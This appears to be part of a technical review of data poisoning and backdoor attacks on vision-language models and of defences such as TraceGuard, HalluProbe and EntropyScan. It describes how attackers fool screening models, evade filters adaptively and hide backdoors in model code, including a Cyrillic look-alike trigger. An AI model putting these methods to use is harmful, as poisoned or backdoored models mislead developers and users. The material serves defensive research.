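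The captions in *ToxicTextCLIP* read naturally, but the attack pairs them with images of a different class, so a check for mismatched images and text can find most of them. The paper reports success rates of up to 95.8% for targeted poisoning and says that the attack bypasses three defences that act during or after training. Li and colleagues, however, found that one of these, RoCLIP, cut the attack's success by 93 percentage points but also lowered normal performance by 18 points.

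### Asking an auditor to look for the attack

If an image-text pair looks fine, a defender could instead ask a strong model to look for signs of poisoning. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this on text in *GREAT*. Their attack targets preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two responses to a request. It adds angry remarks to violent requests and marks the harmful response as better, so the trained model gives harmful answers to angry users. The remarks are varied, ordinary sentences, so a defender has no odd token to search for.

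The auditor was GPT-5.2, which judged 450 clean samples and 50 poisoned ones at three levels of knowledge:

- At the lowest level, it knew only about backdoor attacks in general.
- At the middle level, it was meant to know that the triggers express anger, but not what form they take.
- At the highest level, it also knew to look for an angry remark that seems detached from the request around it.

The true positive rate rose and the false positive rate fell as the auditor's knowledge increased. However, the prompts in the appendix for the two lower levels contain the same five rules, and neither mentions anger, so it isn't clear what extra information the middle auditor had. The highest level depends on the attack joining remarks to requests at random, a flaw that a more careful attacker could presumably avoid.

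Older filters only slightly reduced the attack's success rate in a test where 10% of the data was poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time with triggers that the model hadn't seen in training. Spectral signatures reduced this to 72.5% and activation clustering to 75.2%.

The comparison with images is imperfect because these samples do contain a false label, which marks the harmful response as the preferred one. Dutta and colleagues asked the auditor to find triggers and told it that harmful content alone wasn't evidence of poisoning. Asking it whether the preferred response was better would have been closer to VDC's approach and might have caught more poisoned samples.

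### Looking for influence instead of implausibility

Li and colleagues based their filter, TraceGuard, on the argument that a sample's plausibility is different from its harmful influence. An attacker can make every image-text pair plausible, but a small group of poisoned samples must still push the model in one direction strongly enough to overcome much more clean data.

They express this as an inequality. Let *J* measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds only if the poison raises *J* by at least κ. To a first approximation, the increase is

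Δ*J* = *R* + ε Σ *I*(*z*)

where ε is the poisoning rate, *I*(*z*) is the combined influence of the poisoned samples that share a pattern *z*, and *R* is everything the approximation leaves out. If there are *n* patterns and |*R*| is smaller than κ, at least one pattern must satisfy

*I*(*z*) ≥ (κ − |*R*|) / (ε*n*)

Less poison therefore requires a stronger shared effect. But the bound also gets weaker as *n* grows, so an attacker may be able to spread the effect over many patterns. GREAT used 2,000 different angry remarks in its high-poison tests. These remarks could count as one pattern, anger, but a program that searches for repeated phrases wouldn't find that pattern.

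The inequality is about influence during training, which TraceGuard doesn't measure. It uses six features that might reveal such influence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether these features separate poison from clean data.

### The six features

TraceGuard uses a public CLIP model to compute embeddings for every image and text, then finds each sample's ten nearest neighbours among the images and, separately, among the texts. For example, CLIP might place an altered image of an airplane near images of frogs, but place its caption near other captions about airplanes.

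1. **Image-to-text support** is the average similarity between the sample's text and the texts of its ten nearest images. It is low for the altered airplane, because those texts describe frogs.
2. **Text-to-image support** works in the other direction, comparing the sample's image with the images that belong to its ten nearest texts.
3. **Neighbour disagreement** compares two routes through the data. One goes to the nearest images and from there to the nearest texts, and the other goes to the texts first. For an ordinary airplane, both routes should end at other airplanes. For the altered one, the first ends at frogs and the second at airplanes.
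4. **The image-text support gap** measures how much similarity is lost between the two modalities. If the altered airplane's nearest images have an average similarity of 0.80 to it, but their texts have a similarity of only 0.30 to its text, the gap is 0.50. The program calculates the gap in both directions and keeps the larger one.
5. **Text-span frequency** is the share of the dataset that contains the sample's most common short phrase. Poison that repeats a target phrase may score high, as may ordinary captions that follow a template.
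6. **Text-span erasure gain** is the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase. A high value means that the phrase doesn't fit the texts of similar images.

The neighbour-disagreement score for sample *i* can be written as the length of row *i* of *P*ₓ*P*ᵧ − *P*ᵧ*P*ₓ, where *P*ₓ is the matrix of moves between neighbouring images and *P*ᵧ is the matrix of moves between neighbouring texts.

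Li and colleagues tested the features on five attacks at three strengths, with the number of poisoned samples fixed. Neighbour disagreement, for example, moved further from its clean values as the attacks became more effective. At a false positive rate of 5%, this feature alone detected 90% of the Shadowcast samples and 75% of the MP-Nav samples. No single feature detected more than 28% of the poisoned samples from BadCLIP, a backdoor attack with an optimised visual trigger, so the method combines several features.

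### How the rankings decide what to remove

1. For each feature, TraceGuard ranks all samples from least to most suspicious.
2. It combines these into five rankings. One uses both support scores, one uses neighbour disagreement alone, and two pair erasure gain with either phrase frequency or the support gap. The fifth uses each sample's most suspicious rank on any feature.
3. It counts how many of the five rankings place a sample in their top 10%. The count runs from 0 to 5 and averages 0.5 over the dataset.
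4. It chooses the ranking whose top samples most often rank highly in the others too.
5. It decides how far down that ranking to cut, choosing from a fixed list of fractions between 1% and 70%.
6. It looks for uncommon phrases that recur among the selected samples, then gathers every sample in the dataset that contains one. If no phrases qualify, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking.
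7. It compares any alternative sets found in this way and removes the one whose average count is furthest above that of the remaining data. If no alternative qualifies, it removes the set from step 5.

For a cut at fraction *p*, let *c* be the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Step 5 picks the cut with the highest *p*(*c* − 2) among those where *c* is at least 1. Suppose the top 5% of samples have an average count of 4 and the rest average 0.32. Then *c* is 3.68 and the score is 0.05 × 1.68 = 0.084. If the top 10% have an average count of 3, that cut scores 0.078, so TraceGuard cuts at 5%.

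Steps 6 and 7 can replace most of the initial selection. On MP-Nav, the initial selection contained 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean data, while the final selection contained all the poison and 4.4% of the clean data.

### Results on 19 attacks

TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data across 19 attack configurations. For models trained on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. VDC, which found less than half of the poison in the same data, did better than TraceGuard only on ToxicTextCLIP.

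With BadCLIP++, a stealthier successor to BadCLIP, attack success was 89% without screening and 4% with TraceGuard. Randomly deleting as many samples as TraceGuard removed left it at 89%. The published rates imply that about 300 of the 100,000 samples in this test were poisoned, so only around 6% of the samples TraceGuard removed were poisoned.

A high detection rate again did not guarantee protection. TraceGuard found 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP samples, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, deleting only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the attack working 79% of the time, while deleting all the poison reduced this to 1.6%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 900 poisoned samples. If so, fewer than 80 were enough to keep the attack working.

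Removing matching poison can also lower accuracy on clean inputs, which fell by 18.8 points with Shadowcast and 14.2 with MP-Nav. Accuracy fell just as far when the researchers deleted only the poison, so wrongly removed clean samples weren't the main cause. Because the poisoned samples have truthful descriptions, they may also have taught the model something useful about the concepts in the test.

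Some of the comparisons are unreliable. In the main test, CLIP similarity found 98% of the BadCLIP poison at a false positive rate of 3.6%, but in the experiment on features it found 2% at a rate of 5%. The two experiments may have used different versions of the attack. The simple patch attack's success rate before any defence also varied a lot. Screening with VDC lowered it by 87.5 points, so it started at 87.5% or higher, whereas the figures for TraceGuard imply a starting rate below 50%. It is therefore safer to compare the two filters by detection rate than by reduction in attack success.

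TraceGuard doesn't need to train the victim model. Processing about 590,000 samples took roughly three to four hours.

### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's results on matching poison depend heavily on which model supplies the embeddings. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other models, changing no other settings. Each cell gives the share of poison found, then the share of clean data removed.

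| Embedding model | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% / 7.4% | 100% / 4.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2% / 5.1% | 0% / 5.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.3% | 0% / 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.9% | 100% / 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.4% | 0% / 9.7% |

Only the default model found the MP-Nav poison without discarding half of the clean data. A defender can't tell in advance which embedding model will reveal an unknown attack, so the average of 98.4% probably overstates how well the method would work on new data.

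Detection also depends on the poisoning rate. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where it made up about 0.3% of the data. But when the researchers rebuilt the dataset at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard found none of the poison at the four nonzero rates below 5%, despite removing 10% of each dataset. At 20%, it found all the poison. For an attack that uses an ordinary visual concept as its trigger, detection instead fell as the rate rose, from 100% at a poisoning rate of 10% to 3% at 20%.

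In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew how TraceGuard works. TraceGuard still found all the poison from BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav when the attacker varied the wording of the poisoned text. Changing both images and text reduced detection of BadCLIP++ to 1% in one test, but it also cut the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87% to 8%. This fits the argument that hiding the influence weakens the attack.

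The third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, is a counterexample. With two alternative wordings, detection fell from 100% to 13%, and attack success after screening rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Average attack success without a defence didn't fall, although it varied widely between training runs. An attacker can therefore sometimes evade the filter without making the attack much weaker.

A dataset may also contain more than one attack. TraceGuard removes a single set of samples, which may not cover them all. When the researchers mixed the patch attack with BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ samples but only 5% of the patched ones. In a mixture of four attacks, it found most of the patched samples but almost none from BadCLIP++.

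On data with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the samples from a single source and 20% from a mixture of sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the web-captioned pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 6% of the pairs from COCO's validation set, which would have changed the balance of the training data considerably. Some unnecessary removal is likely because the selection rule removes the top 1% even when no cutoff meets its conditions. The number of samples TraceGuard removes is therefore not evidence of an attack.

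### What each kind of check can catch

The table combines these results with those for the earlier checks. Its "statistical checks" examine the images or their embeddings, and its "corpus-level comparison" uses the same kind of image-text relationships as TraceGuard.

| Poison | Mismatch check | Statistical checks | Corpus-level comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text, no trigger | Usually, unless the classes are similar or the model misreads a repeated picture | Label audits can find it, but trigger detectors can't | Likely if the false text repeats a pattern |
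| False text and a trigger | Usually | Often, depending on the trigger and the poisoning rate | Often, but some rates and mixtures hide it |
| True text and a trigger | Only by accident | Sometimes, but subtle triggers are difficult | Possible, with little evidence so far |
| True text and a subtly altered image, no trigger | Only by accident | Sometimes, especially with a few verified examples | Possible, but very dependent on the embedding model |

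For the last two rows, a defender could run the corpus-level comparison with several embedding models and send every sample that any of them flags to a reviewer. This might catch poison that one model misses, but Li and colleagues didn't test it, and one badly suited model could send half of the clean data to the reviewer.

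## Fooling or compromising the screening model

A semantic check flags the patched frog labelled "airplane" because the screening model recognises a frog. An attacker can evade this check in three ways: by altering the picture so that the model misidentifies it, by adding text or a logo that influences the model's answer, or by getting the defender to use a screening model that itself contains a backdoor.

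| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | The screening model's image encoder, or several similar ones | The picture and its false label | An ordinary frog |
| Added text or graphics | Which words or symbols sway models of this type | The picture and its false label | A frog with writing or a logo |
| Backdoored screening model | Which model the defender will use | That model's training data, weights or code, plus the poisoned samples | A frog, with the trigger if it is visible |

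### Altered pictures and wrong captions

The best evidence on altered pictures comes from captioning. Many developers of text-to-image models now have a vision-language model write new captions for web pictures instead of relying on the text found beside them. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 text-to-image models. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every developer in the survey that documented its captions had used this approach, and all except OpenAI and Google had used a publicly available captioning model.

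Recaptioning stops ordinary dirty-label poison, because a true caption replaces the false one. Wu and colleagues therefore attacked the captioning model. They altered a picture of a statue, for example, so that the model's image encoder gave it features close to those of a cat picture. No colour value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The model then wrote a caption about a cat, so the developer's own pipeline produced the mislabelled pair.

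An attempt counted as a success only if the caption named the cat, left out the statue and matched a cat picture better than the statue picture. An attacker with full access to the captioning model succeeded 71% to 73% of the time on one dataset and 89% to 93% on another. The results were similar across three open models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, and across five ways of asking CogVLM for a caption.

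The researchers then fine-tuned text-to-image models on 12,500 pairs, including 125 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for one of these concepts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to produce it 88% to 98% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. Two larger models, SDXL and FLUX, failed 94% and 99% of the time. A quarter of the training pairs were poisoned, which is a very high dose, but an older model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs failed 97% of the time with 2.5% poisoned. These rates count any picture that CLIP didn't classify as the requested concept, whether or not it showed what the attacker wanted.

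Google's Vertex AI gave the wrong caption for 45% of the pictures that Wu and colleagues altered, and Microsoft's Azure did so for 42%. The researchers then trained text-to-image models on the pictures that had fooled each service, and those models failed 73% and 82% of the time, respectively. The paper's reported attack success rate of over 73% against commercial services refers to these failures, not to the share of pictures miscaptioned. An attacker could realistically select the successful pictures in the same way, because anyone can buy captions for $1.50 or less per thousand and the attack needed only five queries per picture. But the test used only four pairs of concepts, which had been the easiest to attack in earlier experiments, so the average success rate over other pairs may be lower.

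An attack also had to be stronger to fool a model it wasn't prepared against. Pictures prepared against a single captioning model fooled others less than 1% of the time. Pictures prepared against eight public image encoders at once fooled LLaVA 73% of the time, BLIP-3 81% and CogVLM 19%.

### From writing a caption to checking a label

One of the defences Wu and colleagues tested is itself a semantic check, which computes the CLIP similarity between each picture and its new caption. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, the filter removed all the mislabelled pairs. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and altered the pictures to raise their CLIP similarity to the false caption as well. The filter now removed only 6% of the poison, about the same share as for clean pairs. An attacker who knows the CLIP model can therefore get a chosen false text past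 a similarity check. Even without this adjustment, the filter removed only 13% of the pictures prepared against eight encoders.

The evidence on question-answering screens such as VDC is less direct. The alteration changes the features the model uses for every reply, so a model that describes the frog as an airplane will probably also reply that the object can fly and has wings. Asking more questions would then add little protection, because the wrong replies share a cause. Different caption requests gave similar results, which supports this, but the experiment included no yes-or-no questions.

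To fool a screen, an attacker has to make it accept one particular false label. If the altered frog looks like a bird to the screening model, it still doesn't match "airplane", so the screen flags it. Success rates for attacks that only have to cause some wrong answer therefore overstate how often a screen would be fooled. The figures above are a better guide, because the caption had to name the attacker's chosen concept. But the screening model doesn't have to name the airplane unprompted. With VDC, three expected replies out of six are enough for the image to pass.

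The attacker must also supply the false label, whereas an attack on a captioning model needs only the picture. A defender can keep the screening model private so that nobody can test pictures on it in advance. Suppose the model accepts 45% of the altered frogs. To get 100 of them into the dataset, the attacker would have to submit about 220. The model would flag the other 120, and a reviewer who saw that many frogs labelled "airplane" would have good reason to look for more.

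The attack should also be harder on small pictures such as those in CIFAR-10, which have about a thousand times fewer pixels than the 1,024 by 1,024 pictures Wu and colleagues used. Their attack worked less well on the dataset with plainer pictures, perhaps because those pictures had less detail in which to hide the changes.

### Misleading text and graphics

Writing "airplane" across the frog may also fool the screening model. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so models trained on them tend to give visible text too much weight. A program that reads text in images could find pictures with the label written on them, but *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) showed that other words and graphical symbols can also mislead models. Web data contains so much branding that an airline's logo beside the frog, for example,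 might push the model towards "airplane".

The researchers searched for effective additions on five datasets. Some additions reinforced one another and reached a 100% success rate, and the attacks transferred to other models with up to 90% effectiveness. Both figures are maximums, so typical results may be much lower. Still, because the attacks transfer, an attacker may not need access to the screening model and could search for additions on a similar public model instead.

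Qraitem and colleagues also tried a defence in which the prompt accounts for the added text or symbol. It reduced attack success rates by up to 15%, leaving most of the problem unsolved. Deleting every picture that contains text would be too drastic for web data, where signs, packaging and watermarks are common.

A person can see the additions, but a logo on a web picture doesn't look suspicious. If the attacker used the same logo on every poisoned picture, it could also serve as the trigger, but a statistical check would then have a repeated pattern to find. The reported success rates are for models' predictions and don't show how well such pictures would poison a victim model.

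### A screening model with its own backdoor

When the screening model has a backdoor, the attacker puts the backdoor's trigger on poisoned samples so that the model accepts their false labels. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attack methods on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with about 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Two of the attack goals it covers would be useful against a screening model. In concept substitution, the model mistakes one thing for another, such as a frog for an airplane. In perceptual hijacking, the model responds to every picture with the trigger as if it were one chosen picture. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for three of the triggers.

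| Trigger | Substitution, LLaVA | Substitution, Qwen | Hijacking, LLaVA | Hijacking, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.0 | 77.5 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Patch on the image | 17.1 | 19.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Second picture blended in | 70.2 | 36.3 | 93.8 | 72.2 |

The patch was nearly useless, and its modest substitution rates are partly background error, since the same models made the substitution 8% to 11% of the time without the trigger. Text triggers were more reliable, which makes a screen for free-text captions more exposed than one for a fixed list of labels. With a fixed list, the defender writes the questions and the attacker controls only the picture, but captions let the attacker also write part of the text that the screening model receives.

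As with other backdoors, normal accuracy barely changed. The backdoored versions of LLaVA scored about 75 on questions about pictures, compared with 76.7 for the original model.

An attacker doesn't need the screening model's original training data to plant a backdoor in it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes VLOOD, a method that uses data from other sources, although the attacker has to control the training run. An attacker who can only insert poisoned samples must wait for a developer to train on them. For CLIP-type models, those samples could reach the developer through the same web datasets that the defender wants to screen.

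A backdoor can also be in the code that comes with a model. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added a few lines of code that change the model's internal calculations when a trigger appears in the text. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with the question "Is this image harmful?", which is much like a VDC question. Both models answered "no" for every harmful picture in two datasets when the trigger was present, and their accuracy was unchanged when it was absent.

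If the trigger were a label, such as "airplane", the defender could discover the backdoor by asking the screening model the airplane questions about pictures of frogs. Every class needs such a test, because a backdoor for one label would leave the others unaffected. A trigger hidden in a caption is harder to find this way. In tests on image generators, Briglia and colleagues used a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o". Converting look-alike letters to Latin ones before screening would remove that trigger, but it would not remove a trigger made of an unusual word or phrase.

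### Detecting a backdoored model

HalluProbe looks for a word that a model produces too readily. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, argue that poisoned training makes the attacker's target word more likely even without the trigger, though clear pictures normally hide the effect. Their method adds heavy noise to 100 clean pictures. For each one, the model writes one description with settings that amplify unsupported guesses and another with settings that suppress them. The program collects the words that appear only in the amplified description and computes:

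*S* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the most common and second most common words in this collection. If "dog" makes up 6% and the next word 2%, *S* is 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.023, so the program flags the model. A clean model's guesses should vary from picture to picture, with no word dominating.

Guo and colleagues tested three models and six attacks, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean versions for each combination. Accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. In each combination, the method wrongly flagged one or two of the 24 clean models. These false alarms are tolerable when choosing a screening model, because the defender can pick another.

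The six attacks all predate HalluProbe, so these results don't measure how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. The researchers suggest that stronger amplification might reveal clean-label backdoors, but they give no test results. HalluProbe also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on commercial services that only return answers. A backdoor could also make a screening model answer "yes", and HalluProbe might well miss this backdoor because that word would rarely appear in a description.

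EntropyScan compares a suspect model with the official release of the same architecture. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, show both models 200 clean pictures and measure how the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over each picture. If *p*ⱼ is the share of that attention on part *j* of the picture, the measure is:

*H* = 1 − Σ*p*ⱼ²

MISF applies the same formula to class probabilities. The program standardises the values with the official model's mean and standard deviation, then computes an AUC for how well the size of the deviations separates the two models. It flags the suspect model if the AUC is 0.8 or above.

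EntropyScan detected about 97% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones, taking between four and five seconds per model. Its average AUC was 0.966. Its reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985, but the F1 column appears to contain simple averages of the two. Averaging barely changes EntropyScan's score, but it inflates the score of activation clustering, which gets 0.5 on an attack where it detected none of the backdoored models.

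Ge and colleagues tested an informed attacker, who trained the backdoored model to keep its attention close to that of a clean one. At the strongest setting, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, barely above the threshold, and the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 70%. They see this as evidence of resilience, but the attacker nearly escaped detection while losing only 11 percentage points of success, so a slightly stronger setting might have evaded detection.

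EntropyScan is also less useful because it needs an official release of the model. A defender who has one can often use it as the screening model and ignore the suspect version. The method is more helpful when the defender needs a model that someone else fine-tuned, perhaps for medical scans. It can't reveal a backdoor in the official release, because it compares the suspect model against that release.

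### Several unrelated screening models

A picture that fools one model may not fool another, so using several models can help, but the protection depends on how the defender combines their answers. Wu and colleagues had three models caption each picture and used CLIP similarity to choose among the captions. The attacker knew about CLIP and had raised the similarity of the false caption. When the system always kept the caption with the highest similarity, it chose a wrong one 99% of the time. When it chose more randomly, the rate fell to 38%, but the text-to-image model trained on the resulting data still failed 60% of the time.

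The 38% rate is close to the one in three that would result if most pictures fooled only one of the three captioning models. In that case, a screen that rejects a picture when any model flags it would do much better. The attack on eight encoders fooled CogVLM only 19% of the time, so at most 19% of those pictures could have passed such a screen if it used CogVLM, LLaVA and BLIP-3. The researchers didn't test this rule, and an attacker who knew all three models could prepare the pictures against all of them.

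The models should have different image encoders, since models with different names can share one. Wu and colleagues think CogVLM was harder to fool because its encoder is newer and differently trained. Different encoders may help less against misleading logos, which can transfer well between models. Using several models also increases false flags. If each of three models wrongly flags 2.75% of clean pictures, together they could wrongly flag up to 8.25%.

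### Checks on transformed copies

Compression or blurring can easily disrupt small pixel changes, so a defender can apply either to a copy of each picture and question the model about the copy. The table shows how often captioning models still gave the wrong caption.

| Transformation | Basic attack | Attack adapted to JPEG compression and the CLIP filter | Attack on eight encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
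| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 77% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 42% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 63% | 70% |

JPEG compression completely stopped the basic attack but did little against an attacker who expected it. Adapting the attack to JPEG also made it more robust to blur and noise. The attack on eight encoders was similarly robust without being adapted to any of these transformations, presumably because changes that work on many encoders are less fragile.

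Compression takes little computing, so it is probably still worth using against less careful attackers. A screen could also compare the model's answers before and after, since a frog that the model classifies as an airplane only before compression is suspicious. This comparison won't expose a backdoor in the screening model if the trigger is a patch that remains visible after compression.

A stronger method, DiffPure, uses an image generator to remove the altered pixels. It reduced wrong captions to 1.7%, even for pictures adapted to JPEG and the CLIP filter, but the attacker hadn't adapted them to DiffPure. It also damaged clean pictures. The average CLIP similarity between captions and the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24, low enough for a standard quality filter to discard over a quarter of the dataset. A developer can use purified copies only for screening and train on the originals,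 but the screening model would still get less detail and probably flag more clean pictures. Purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics processor, or about 45 seconds each.

### An independent statistical check

A statistical check can catch poisoned samples that the screening model accepts, if it doesn't make the same mistake. If the check uses the screening model's image encoder, the altered frog's embedding may also fall among those of real airplanes. A label audit on embeddings from an unrelated encoder would be better.

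The check can look for signs other than triggers. Gupta and Passerone's detectors recognise pixel changes made to fool a classifier, which are much more like this attack than like a white square, although the detectors did worse when the changes were subtle. Wu and colleagues tried using the text-to-image model's loss on each pair, which tended to be higher for mislabelled pictures. This removed 45% of the poison while flagging 5% of clean pairs. That would leave about 69 of the 125 mislabelled pictures per concept, and in a separate test, 50 to 75 made the model fail 82% to 87% of the time.

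The loss filter's performance against an attacker who knew of it was not reported. Evidence from other systems is mixed. CGD still worked with a backdoored CLIP, though only in tests with a simple patch, because the victim classifier's own loss revealed the poisoned samples. Attackers who knew about TraceGuard sometimes got past it by rewording the poisoned text.

### Verified model origin

A checksum or digital signature can confirm that the defender has the same files the publisher released. This protects against someone replacing the files after release, but not against a publisher who trained on poisoned data or deliberately planted a backdoor.

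The defender should verify the code as well as the weights. Model libraries can run the publisher's custom code when they load a model, and Briglia and colleagues relied on this in one of their examples. Loading the weights with a trusted copy of the architecture's code would remove a backdoor in the publisher's code, but not one in the weights.

Reading a model's code is an unreliable way to find a backdoor. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models. The backdoors changed no more than about 1.5% of each file. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the one in the other model. A full review would be harder, because these participants received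 only the relevant files.

An automated monitor did better. It learned from clean inputs how a model's internal representations normally change from layer to layer, then flagged new inputs that didn't fit. On Qwen3-VL, it detected all 500 inputs with the trigger and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the clean ones. On BLIP, it detected 92.4% of the inputs with the trigger and wrongly flagged 9.9% of the clean ones. It also correctly identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases.

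Even at a false alert rate of 2.6%, the 300,000 replies that VDC needs for CIFAR-10 would produce about 7,800 false alerts. Counting the words that the monitor attributes each alert to would be more practical than reading every alert, since a real trigger should appear repeatedly. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers, but they didn't test this.
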